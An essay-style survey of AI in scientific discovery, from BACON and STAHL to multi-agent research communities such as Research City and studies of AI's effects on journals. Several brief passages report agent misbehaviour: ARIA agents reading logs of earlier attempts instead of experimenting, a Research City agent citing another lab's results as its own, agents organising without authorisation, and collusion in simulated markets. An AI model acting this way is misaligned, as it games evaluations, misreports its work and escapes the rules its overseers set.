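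The answer is clearer in a case Heeffer describes. Another version of BACON found the law of refraction, by which the sines of light's angles outside and inside water are in a fixed ratio. The programmers gave it the sines, but for centuries scholars had relied on a table of angles from Ptolemy. As the angle in air increases in steps of ten degrees, the angle in water increases by 8 degrees, then 7.5, then 7, and so on, each increase half a degree smaller than the last. Real measurements would not be so regular, and Heeffer argues that ancient astronomers often constructed tables by arithmetical rules of this kind. A program fitting curves to Ptolemy's figures would have discovered the rule behind the table instead of the law of refraction.

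Simon's group had conceded part of this before the dispute began. In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) said that they were mainly studying how scientists get from data to laws, and that gathering the data was also an important part of discovery. But they also called Kepler's third law a product of pure induction, and Simon continued to claim that the programs started from essentially the same conditions as the human discoverers, which was not true for refraction, at least. Simon and Yulin Qin later gave university students Kepler's figures without saying what the numbers stood for, and some of the students found the law. This suggests that finding the formula was one of the easier parts of Kepler's job.

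Some of these replies are much weaker against today's AI agents. BACON needed someone to choose its columns, but an agent can search a database and choose its own data. Anthropic's agents did this when they found the repeats in jumbo phages, although people had told them which enzymes to start from. People also had to interpret BACON's output because the program had no concept of a planet, whereas a language model can explain what a formula implies about planets.

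Collins also argued in 2011 that nobody could foresee how to give a machine the understanding that people get from living in a society. As an example, he deliberately misspelled "jagged" as "jaged" and pointed out that a spell-checker would have to understand his paragraph to leave the word alone. Current language models can do this easily, so a machine can evidently learn from text much of what he had in mind.

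His argument about noise has held up better. Millikan set aside drops that did not fit and was right about the electron, but an agent in the experiments by Ríos-García and colleagues set aside a mismatch between its proposed molecule and the measured spectrum and was wrong. Good and bad reasons for discarding data can look similar when written down, and telling them apart takes a sense of how instruments go wrong. When the result itself is in dispute, that judgment runs into the experimenter's regress again.

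The newer systems do not support Slezak's argument, because a program that has learned from the writings of millions of people is not isolated from society. Its discoveries could show that a machine can do science, but not that science is possible without a community.

### Proposing a new framework

BACON looked for regularities among quantities that people had already defined, but Lavoisier's achievement was different. Simon's group came closer to it with STAHL, a program named after the phlogiston chemist. Its main rule, as Alai explains in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, is that if two substances react to form a third, the third is composed of the other two. When the programmers described reactions as phlogiston theorists did, STAHL inferred that charcoal is made of phlogiston and ash. From some of Priestley's results it had to conclude that mercury is a component of mercury.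 When they described reactions in terms of oxygen, it gave the modern answers. STAHL could do normal science in either paradigm but could not move from one to the other.

Modern networks can also predict well without finding the underlying theory. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* contrasts Kepler's laws, which describe orbits, with Newton's theory, which explains them. In the study it describes, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict them accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, but its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between samples of solar systems.

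*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack abduction, the leap from a surprising result to a hypothesis that would explain it. It says that Einstein made such leaps by mentally simulating physical situations as if he were in them. This may be true of him, but Lavoisier reached his theory largely by trusting the measurements from his balance. Alai mentions an older objection, from the philosophers Larry Laudan and Marcello Pera, that abduction tells a scientist which hypothesis to pursue only after she has thought of it. If so, nobody has a full account of how people make the leap, and it is hard to prove that machines can't make it.

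Experiments might settle the question, but today's models were trained on the history of science and can repeat the right answer from memory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how much this matters. The researchers gave a small open-weight model from OpenAI two explanations of the same findings and asked which one reinterpreted them, so guessing would score 50%. In one episode, distant exploding stars looked fainter than expected, either because dark energy was speeding up the expansion of the universe or because grey dust was dimming them. The researchers then repeated the test with arbitrary labels in place of every name, both with and without the statistics on how well each explanation fitted.

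| Episode | Real names | Labels, with statistics | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed controls | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Relativity was the exception because the model could recognise its algebra under any labels. Excluding relativity, the model was right on only 17 of 48 trials with labels and statistics. Memory may not explain the whole difference, though. The researchers made up the two controls, so they were probably not in the model's training data, and the model still did far better on them with real names. Names also convey what a theory is about, and a scientist would struggle without them too.

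Mishra, Sahu and colleagues also remove technical terms in *AInstein*, where they rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles for a model to solve. A model may still recognise a famous idea in disguise, as the relativity result shows.

Other researchers test models on discoveries that the models cannot have read about. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) set models tasks in materials science and gene regulation whose answers appeared after the models' training ended, and counted only exact matches as discoveries. It argues that models' capacity for discovery comes from facts that occur only once in the training data. *GIANTS* (2026) asks a model to reconstruct a paper's main insight from the earlier papers it builds on. Both tests need an answer key written in terms that scientists already understand. In 1770, for example, an examiner who asked what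 a calx contains could not have marked "oxygen" correct, because chemists did not yet have the concept.

A more direct approach is to train a model only on text from before a revolution. The developer of *GPT-1900* did this with books and newspapers from before 1900, although the standard version includes some later data. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes this and describes a cleaner version. *GPT-1905* extends the cutoff to just before Einstein's papers of that year, so its training text covers Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity. These models have only 3.29 billion weights. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford made a larger one, talkie (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*), which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. All are small by current standards, so if one of them failed to invent relativity,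 that would tell us little about what a stronger model could do.

Success would also need careful interpretation. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how the developer used reinforcement learning to train the model further to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for the photoelectric effect, radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay. Later versions scored better on the project's own physics test. But the person who chose these experiments knew that they would lead to a revolution, while physicists at the time did not know which anomalies would. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, proposed an unseen planet, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for another unseen planet, but explaining its orbit required a new theory of gravity.

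Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a stricter procedure. A committee of experts would choose a historical breakthrough without telling the developers in advance, and the system would receive all the knowledge available before the breakthrough and nothing later. They acknowledge that preparing such a dataset would be hard. A complete dataset would include anomalies that led nowhere, so the system would have to work out which anomalies mattered.

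ARIA (2026), a British research agency, has agents work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds rather than using cases from history. In early runs, some agents looked through logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting. On one of its two benchmarks, ARIA reports the best of three runs in each world. Scientists facing an unknown law could not pick the best of three theories this way, because they would have no answer to check them against.

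Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wants tests of whether models challenge what they learned in training and ask questions that open new lines of research. Existing tests hardly measure this because people usually set the problem, so even a perfect score would not show whether a machine could notice that a field needed a new framework.

### Judging it early

A new paradigm usually starts with more promise than results, as Alai notes, so the scientists who first take it up have to bet on it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how physicists reacted when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed in 1887 to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Many, including Michelson, still believed in the ether. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the effect. By 1905 his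 theory and Einstein's gave the same predictions for such experiments, so physicists could not choose between them on accuracy. Those who preferred Einstein's did so largely because it was simpler and seemed more promising.

Machines could help most with judging a framework's fruitfulness, which people can normally do only after years of work. An operator could set 500 agents to work on puzzles within each framework for a month and compare the results. Chemists in 1780 could not make such a comparison, because trying each new framework took up part of someone's career. The comparison would be most useful in mathematics or in fields with plenty of existing data. Lavoisier's supporters also needed new experiments, such as those showing that water is a compound, and more agents would not have sped up the apparatus.

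The operator would also have to decide which puzzles to include. A phlogiston theorist would want the agents to explain why metals are alike, and Lavoisier would want them to account for changes in weight. Such a trial could show what each framework explains well, but it could not replace the argument over what chemistry should explain.

Kuhn's warning about a shared formula applies especially to copies of one model. If they all weigh his five standards the same way, they will tend to change theories together. An operator could avoid this by having different copies weigh the standards differently. In the earlier example, agents that weighed the standards equally would work on X, and those that counted simplicity double would work on Y. This variety should be easier to arrange among agents than among people, but the operator would have to accept that some agents would spend a long time on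 the wrong theory.

### Winning over the community

Besides his experiments, Lavoisier and his allies relied on new chemical names, a textbook and, from 1789, their own journal. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan defended phlogiston in a book in 1787. Marie-Anne Paulze Lavoisier translated it into French, and her husband's group published the translation with a reply to each part. Kirwan gave up phlogiston in 1791. A machine could certainly write the textbook and the replies, but it is less certain that opponents would listen. Kirwan may have changed his mind partly because chemists he respected had already changed theirs.

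The physicist Max Planck thought that such conversions were rare, and that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Kuhn quoted him with approval. The evidence is mixed. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond found in 1978 that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in whether British scientists of Darwin's time accepted evolution.

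Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin examined the idea on a larger scale in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield and outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They found little sign that the eminent scientists had used control over journals or grants to keep outsiders away, and outsiders seem mostly to have been reluctant to challenge them.

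The deaths came at unpredictable times, so this is good evidence that a dominant scientist can hold back new approaches. It is weaker evidence about revolutions, since a subfield can gain new authors and ideas without changing its paradigm. It also concerns who enters a field, not whether older scientists change their minds.

A developer can retrain a population of AI researchers at once, without waiting for a generation to pass. If Lavoisier's opponents had been copies of one model, they could all have been using the new chemical names within a week. But retraining critics skips the work of persuading them, which also tests the theory. Kirwan's objections forced Lavoisier's group to defend each of its claims in print. If a developer retrained the copies before such a test and the new theory were wrong, the mistake would spread just as fast. Lavoisier wrongly thought that all acids contain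 oxygen, and chemists took decades to correct him.

Retraining a model may also not have the effect that a scientist's death has in Azoulay's study. When a scientist dies, she no longer reviews papers, hires people or attends conferences, but her papers stay in the literature that models learn from. If her followers wrote most of that literature, a model trained on it will probably keep favouring her approach, much as a model trained on the medical literature of 1975 would have attributed ulcers to acid. Researchers who use such models could also end up studying a narrower range of subjects, because the models would tend to favour well-documented ones.

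A developer could imitate turnover by regularly adding models trained on different literature, and could keep some copies of the old model running as opponents. Human science can't keep such opponents indefinitely, because the last people who really understood a defeated theory eventually die. The old copies could keep looking for things the new theory explains badly. Phlogiston chemists, for example, could have kept pointing out that the new theory didn't explain well why metals resemble one another. Physicists explained this only in the twentieth century, by the way electrons move through a metal.

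## Research communities made of AI systems

A developer who keeps copies of an old model running as opponents of a new one has started to design a scientific community. Computer scientists have been trying to do this for more than forty years. In 1981 Kornfeld and Hewitt, in *The Scientific Community Metaphor*, pointed out that scientific communities are extremely successful at solving problems and that their members work in parallel, and proposed organising computer programs in the same way. In their programming language, Ether, many small programs ran at once, some proposing ideas and others supporting or opposing them. The programs shared a record that they could add to but not erase, so a correction had to be a new entry, as in a journal. Ether's programmers had to write the rules by which each program proposed or objected, whereas language models can come up with their own proposals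 and objections.

### Teams that work on one project

Google's AI co-scientist, a team of agents built on the company's Gemini models, takes a research goal from a scientist and proposes hypotheses to test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes one agent that reviews the hypotheses, another that ranks them in a tournament and a third that rewrites them. In some matches, the ranking agent stages a debate over two hypotheses and picks a winner. It keeps score with the Elo system from chess, in which a win over a strong opponent raises a rating more than a win over a weak one. The reviewing agent then checks the results for recurring faults and adjusts its later reviews.

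The team therefore performs criticism and much of peer review. But a high rating shows only that a model from the same family repeatedly rated the hypothesis above its competitors, and it takes an experiment to find out whether the hypothesis is true. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports laboratory tests of some of the leukaemia drugs the system suggested, and warns against mistaking a hypothesis that is specific enough to test for a discovery.

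Kyle Swanson and colleagues organised their Virtual Lab, described in *Nature* in 2025, like a small research group. One AI agent led the group as principal investigator, and others acted as specialists and a critic. The agents designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind to the virus that causes COVID-19, and people then made and tested the nanobodies.

Both teams leave replication to people, and neither has rivals or a way to earn credit. Lee and colleagues would not call such a team a society, because its members have no objectives that could conflict with the team's. They also require a society to have shared rules, autonomy, and a large population in sustained contact, and they think no existing system fully meets all four conditions. Science may not need all four, because a critic who shares the team's goal can still find an error, though it has less reason than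 a rival to keep looking.

### Journals and preprint servers for agents

Other developers have built places for agents to publish, which Helen Longino would call venues. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) proposed aiXiv, an open preprint server for research by autonomous systems, with several tiers of review and an easier route to ordinary journals. *aiXiv* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presented the platform later that year. *AiraXiv* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar platform where people and AI systems are both authors and readers, and authors keep revising their papers in response to feedback. ICAIS, a 2025 conference, took submissions through AiraXiv. *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes ClawInstitute, where agents discuss and criticise one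 another's research.

MoltJournal, Petter Törnberg's experimental journal, goes further in writing down its rules. They form a constitution that has numbered versions and that software can read, and a public log records what editors and reviewers do. Anyone can therefore see which rule was in force when an editor accepted a paper. Törnberg offers the journal as an illustration and reports no results from it yet.

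These platforms provide review, and some also keep a public record of corrections. They do not control which agents get computing power for research, so they have little influence over whether anyone attempts a replication. When other agents accept a paper, the wider scientific community has not certified it. People still have to decide whether to use it, as they did with the papers after Agents4Science.

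### Research City

Research City, described in *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, October 2026), combines most of the functions in one population. The paper reports that about ten thousand agents have done research there, including a few hundred principal investigators. Each principal investigator belongs to a lab with a short mandate and keeps its identity, memory and public record from one project to the next. Principal investigators also have different dispositions. Mavericks propose risky work, followers extend work that already shows results, and sceptics propose replications and attempts at refutation.

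The labs compete for computing power, which the builders price in dollars. A round of research works like this:

1. A call goes out to some or all of the labs. It states a brief, a budget and a time horizon.
2. Every principal investigator in those labs either writes a proposal or declines, with a written argument against doing the work.
3. Three judges score each proposal separately. One asks whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and another whether it is a bet worth taking.
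4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants, within the budget.
5. Each funded principal investigator directs about a hundred agents, who do the work and report where every number came from.

The labs have filed about 150 proposals and received a few dozen grants. No person had to act between the opening of a call for proposals and the first reports. The principal investigators periodically present their results at a conference, and the conference papers join the literature that later proposals draw on. The builders space these meetings out so that the labs do not all settle on an early favourite, which is the danger in Zollman's model.

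Sceptics apply for the same grants as everyone else, and they never exchange messages with the principal investigators whose work they check. The builders cite evidence that language-model critics give in to peer pressure. A sceptic gets its grant before anyone knows the result, so it keeps its funding whether the claim survives or fails. This removes one of the main reasons human scientists avoid replication, which is that it brings them little credit. However, the builders have not decided how much a negative result should add to a lab's reputation, and reputation could affect later grants.

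The lack of communication between sceptics and the labs they check in Research City also has a disadvantage. A human replicator whose experiment fails can call the original laboratory and ask, for example, how short the wires were. A sceptic has only the written record, though an agent's record can be much more complete than a journal article.

One person, whom the builders call the mayor, governs the city. The mayor writes the calls, chooses which labs receive them, sets the judges' instructions and decides how much computing power the city has. The mayor assigns no tasks, but has roughly as much influence over research as a national funding agency. The city does not address what Philip Kitcher calls the Interest Problem, because a single person decides whose concerns the research serves.

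The builders acknowledge several problems. The judge that rates boldness scores proposals about 12 points out of 100 lower than the other two judges do, either because few proposals are bold or because that judge is too harsh. One small call for proposals attracted nearly a hundred, because an agent can write one with almost no effort. Another agent looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results, which would lead to a misconduct inquiry for a human scientist.

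Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) designed ClawdLab after studying Moltbook, and describe it in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*. Like Research City, ClawdLab has labs led by principal investigators. Its critics judge each task before the lab spends anything on it. Research City is unusual in having labs compete for a common budget.

### A claim about growing language models

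The mayor's only direction to the city was to improve pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. After reading the literature, the labs proposed to study growth, a method in which a developer trains a small model and then enlarges it instead of training the large model from scratch.

One lab measured a small gain from growing a small model into a large one. It left open whether the compute used to train the small model should count, and whether the gain came from that model's weights or from the training schedule that growth imposes. Another lab reported that whether growth helped depended on which compute was counted. Suppose training a large model from scratch takes 100 units of compute, training a small one takes 30, and enlarging the small one to reach the same quality as the large one takes 80. Growth saves 20% if the developer already has the small model,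 but uses 10% more if she has to train it first.

The mayor wrote narrower calls in response to these papers and sent one of them to every lab. A lab that had taken no part in the early work proposed to rebuild the whole training process and repeat the comparison, this time counting the small model's training as part of the grown model's. It reassembled the training text from scratch. Its ordinary models performed quite differently from those in the earlier paper, so it compared its grown models only with its own ordinary ones.

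The advantage was more than twice as large as before. The grown model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text, was 17% lower. The lab estimated that growing a model could match the quality of ordinary training with about 30% less computing power. It trained each kind of model three times from different random starting points, and the gap between the two kinds was nearly a hundred times the spread among the ordinary models.

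Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a fault in the rebuilt process could have affected all six runs. An effect twice the size also doesn't simply confirm the first result, because the benefit of growth may depend on the training text, or one of the labs may have made a mistake.

Several labs that had exchanged no messages also tested the claim, and they did not all agree. The city's position is now split between their answers, and the mayor has opened another call to settle the question.

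The split is more encouraging than agreement would have been, because language models tend to produce the same ideas. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which about 95% of 4,000 research ideas from a language model were duplicates. If the labs had only given their opinions, they might well have agreed for no good reason. They disagreed after running experiments, and the city kept the disagreement on record instead of taking a vote.

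However, the labs here may differ only because some were careless. When agents reanalysed published data in the study by Kohler and colleagues, their estimates often changed from one run to the next. The mayor could check for carelessness by having each lab rerun another's code, and by giving all of them a comparison whose answer people already know. Another reason for caution is that one agent cited another lab's experiment, which showed that labs can influence each other without exchanging messages.

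All of this comes from the builders' own account, and nobody outside had reviewed the city's papers when the account was published. The builders suggest that a central planner would have had to realise in advance that the accounting was the problem, whereas the city funded a lab that had already noticed it. But the mayor had read the labs' papers before writing the later calls, so a person helped steer the work towards that question.

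### Rules for people and rules for agents

Research City takes most of its institutions from human science. Törnberg gives three reasons why rules made for people may not suit agents. First, research used to take so much effort that reviewers could more or less keep up. The hundred proposals for one small call are an example of what happens when that effort disappears. Second, scientists keep their names, so a bad reputation follows them. Third, human reviewers bring partly independent knowledge, while agents that seem separate may share a model and its errors. Agents may also respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways, so he presents his seven principles as hypotheses to test.

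| Principle | What it could mean for research agents | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contribution | Operators review other papers to earn the right to submit | Reviews are superficial |
| Accountable, contestable authority | Editors earn their power through good decisions, and authors can appeal | Established editors reward conformity |
| Separation of functions | Reviewers judge whether a claim is sound separately from whether it matters | The two kinds of judgement are hard to coordinate |
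| Pluralism and independence | Reviewers use different models and record their views before seeing anyone else's | Different models still share errors |
| Criticism and correction | Papers stay open to challenge, and corrections reach later work that relied on them | Critics raise endless unproductive challenges |
| Human direction, delegated autonomy | People set the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods | Agents chase measurable progress and miss the unexpected |
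| Learning and adaptation | People compare rules by experiment and revise them | Agents develop habits that get round the rules |

The third principle departs furthest from current practice. Journals judge soundness and importance together, partly because they have had limited space, and this has put replications and negative results at a disadvantage. A journal for agents could publish every sound paper and use importance only to decide what to recommend. This would suit Research City's sceptics, whose most useful papers may be dull. It would also let reviewers concentrate on catching errors, since there is stronger evidence that machines can do this than that they can judge significance.

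Törnberg and the builders of Research City disagree about appeals. In Research City, a principal investigator whose proposal fails cannot reply to the judges, because the builders fear that any exchange between them could allow collusion. Törnberg wants authors to be able to contest decisions before an independent body. Longino's account supports his view, since judges who never hear a reply have no chance to learn that their criticism was mistaken. One compromise would be to let the applicant post a single public reply for a new panel to read.

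Agents have also organised themselves without authorisation, as some did in July 2026. Telling agents to follow the rules is probably not enough. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated markets in which severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6% when the system enforced its rules, while a written instruction not to collude made no reliable difference. Laboratories differ from markets, but the result favours building rules into the software. Even then, the software can enforce only the rules its designers thought of. Research City, for example, kept the labs' identities separate but not the list of jobs on their shared computers.

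### Organised and unorganised populations

Researchers could test whether these institutions help by giving two populations the same models, tasks and computing power. One would have labs, grants, reviewers and sceptics, and the other would have only a shared workspace. If the organised population produced more results that held up, the institutions would be part of the reason. Otherwise, the computing power that went into proposals and reviews would have been better used for research.

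Nobody appears to have done this with thousands of agents. Asaria and colleagues built Research City partly to do so, but have not yet compared it with an unorganised swarm or a central planner. They intend to measure the variety of the funded work, the results per dollar, and whether the judges' scores predict later reviews. Törnberg proposes similar experiments that would change one rule at a time and then several together, using manuscripts with known errors and problems with checkable answers. He would measure separately whether the agents stayed within their limits, since they could become more productive while ignoring them.

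A swarm of AI agents could be hard to beat in mathematics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that OpenAI used about ten thousand agents for its Navier–Stokes proof. The two researchers behind the paper also gave their own swarms a field to work on and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, which the researchers estimate would take them months to review. They have found no major scientific error in what they have checked so far. Lean can check formal proofs without help from sceptics or judges, so a fair comparison should include experimental problems too. It should also count the hours people spend checking, because producing twice as many papers achieves little if nobody can tell which ones are right.

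Two smaller experiments come close to the comparison. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) had 16 agents search cancer data for 40 rounds. The agents reviewed one another's papers anonymously, built up reputations and kept an archive of accepted work. Another group had the same budget but worked independently. An expert rated the top 25 findings from each group and judged the organised group's more novel and of higher quality. Almost half of the independent agents' findings overlapped substantially, so the researchers had to remove duplicates before picking 25.

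However, the independent agents could not see one another's findings. A simple shared list might have prevented most of the duplication without reviewers or reputations. The agents also ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) comes closer to separating the effects of different institutions. Its nine agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, build prediction programs. Three analysts propose experiments, and the other six agents carry them out. The agents form teams, comment on proposals before anyone runs them, and keep a list of dead ends. The researchers removed one feature at a time, then had every agent work alone.

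| Task | Full organisation | No analysts | No comments | Fixed teams | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which drugs block a heart channel | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
| Predicting communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.858 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.435 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.813 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.784 |
| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9817 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 | 0.9833 |

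The full organisation did best on all four tasks, but teams missing a feature sometimes did worse than agents working alone, as every such team did on the heart-channel task. This pattern may not be real, because each figure is a single score and some of the differences could be due to chance. If it is, a designer cannot assume that each institution copied from human science will bring a small improvement by itself.

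Gao and colleagues matched the computing power used for experiments but not the amount of text the language models processed. In their main comparison with a single agent, the organised team processed more text, so its advantage may come partly from extra thinking that an unorganised group could also have done. Every task also had a numerical score that the agents could use to check whether they were improving, so there was little need for anyone to certify the results.

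Even if organised populations clearly did better in a fair comparison, defenders of the remedy thesis could say that today's agents, like people, need critics because they make mistakes. Repeating the comparison with each new generation of models would test that reply. If the advantage shrank as individual agents improved, the institutions would look like a remedy for the agents' limits. The constitutive thesis would be harder to dismiss if much better agents still gained just as much from being organised.

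## Human communities that use AI

Most scientists who use AI work in mixed communities, where people still decide which claims to accept. Unlike Research City, these communities have existed long enough for researchers to measure some of AI's effects on them.

### More papers, narrower topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study, covering 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75%. Most of this period was before ChatGPT, so the AI was often an older kind of machine learning, such as a network that classifies images.

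Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner on average.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that places each paper as a point in an abstract space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They then compared how widely batches of papers from each field were spread. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds" because their members work near the same popular problem without building on each other's results. The most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI needs data, so researchers use it most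 where data are plentiful.

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. The productivity gap remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but some of it may come from how they counted AI users. In their career data, a scientist is an AI user if she has published a paper that used AI, which gives prolific scientists more chances to qualify. If one paper in a hundred used AI at random, someone with ten papers would have about a 10% chance of qualifying, and someone with thirty about 26%.

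The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science today with science before AI. Since AI papers are under 1% of the total, they would narrow a field's range of topics only if they replaced work on other topics. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) comes closer to measuring a change over time. It reports that the use of language models first widened the range of research in medicine and later narrowed it.

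In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) removed scientists' own choices from the comparison by having AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same area and stayed much closer to the agents' starting literature than later human work. This is good evidence about what agents propose, but scientists might still choose the unusual proposals.

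### What happened at one journal

The editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, could also see unpublished papers. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. Submissions rose by 42% between 2022–23 and 2024–25. The number of papers with little or no AI writing fell, so papers with more of it account for the increase.

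The editors used a commercial detector to score each abstract from 0% (human) to 100% (AI). The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Editors rejected without review | Editors invited a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

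Abstracts also became harder to read, scoring 1.28 standard deviations lower on a standard readability formula in January 2026 than in January 2021. The formula penalises long words and sentences, so a low score does not show that the argument is bad, and the AI-written abstracts were more specific and hedged less. The rejections are more informative, because editors were judging the research and probably did not know which papers a model had written.

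But they don't show that using AI gets a paper rejected. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer had a significant effect on the decision. Authors with weaker papers may rely on AI more. Abstracts are also an imperfect guide to the full paper, since some manuscripts with human-looking abstracts had bodies full of AI writing.

The evidence about incentives is somewhat stronger. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their publications in a list of leading journals, and some schools then published much more there. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had published about as much before 2005 but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, the responsive schools increased their submissions by about 1.2 papers a year more than the others, and nearly all the difference came from papers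 with AI scores above 15%. The researchers had classified the schools using earlier data, so AI use cannot explain which schools counted as responsive. The two groups could still differ in other ways, but the result fits the view that competition for credit encourages haste and that AI makes haste easier.

Gartenberg and colleagues could compare reviews of the same manuscript and account for each reviewer's habits. Reviews with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data. Reviewers may use AI mainly when they are short of time, so time pressure could explain part of this difference. The AI reviews had no detectable effect on editors' decisions, perhaps because editors gave more weight to the human ones.

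Nearly all the papers the journal later published had abstracts that scored as human-written. People could still certify claims at the journal, but to keep up it had to increase its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60.

### Illusions of understanding

Counting papers can't reveal whether scientists understand more. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, without noticing. They describe three mistaken beliefs:

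- **Explanatory depth.** A scientist whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy thinks she knows why it happens.
- **Exploratory breadth.** Scientists take the questions that AI tools can help with to be all the questions worth testing.
- **Objectivity.** Scientists think that an AI tool has no point of view, or that it can represent every point of view, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

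The first has the most direct support. In experiments, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, though nobody had explained it to them. People who search the internet for explanations make a similar mistake. These experiments did not test scientists using AI in their own fields, where expertise might protect them from this mistake.

The second illusion has a precedent in psychology. When online studies became popular, researchers relied more on questionnaires and less on measures of behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to put online. The shift towards plentiful data that Hao and colleagues found is consistent with this illusion but does not prove it, because a scientist can choose an easy topic and still know what she has left out.

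Messeri and Crockett's larger worry is a scientific monoculture, in which one set of methods and one point of view crowd out the rest. A farmer who grows a single crop gets a bigger harvest but can lose all of it to one disease. Similarly, a field whose members all rely on the same tools may have nobody able to notice what the tools miss. Better models would not remove this risk, because scientists would have even more reason to use them. Crockett has since recommended open models, tools built for specific tasks, and continued support for ethnographic work that computers handle badly.

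AI tools can also counter a monoculture by bringing in neglected research. A botanist in 1880 who asked a modern search tool for experiments that counted inherited traits might well have found Mendel's paper. But to run that search, she would have had to think that counting traits was worthwhile, unlike most of her colleagues.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions evidence that AI has drawn attention to less-explored areas in some fields. It also describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes familiar problems easier to work on, so scientists do more of that work, while highly capable AI leads them to more novel research. If he is right, Hao and colleagues' data on older tools are a poor guide to the effects of the newest ones.

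AI might also bring in new people. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) cites research suggesting that technologies that make expertise easier to share can broaden participation in science. But at *Organization Science*, editors rejected papers without review far more often when all the authors worked in countries where English is not the main language, and using AI to write did not reduce the gap. Help with prose may be the least important kind of help, though. The detector could not measure what an outsider gains by using a model to learn a method or find a dataset.

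### Understanding as an aim of science

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) ask whether people would still have a reason to do science if AI were more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at its core tasks.

Heidari and Mohseni's answer depends on the difference between knowledge and understanding. A person can know from a reliable source that a vaccine works, but to understand why it works, she has to grasp the explanation herself. They hold that one indispensable aim of science is an understanding that people share, pass on to new researchers and use for human ends. An archive of correct answers that nobody could explain would not achieve this aim, even if a highly reliable machine produced it.

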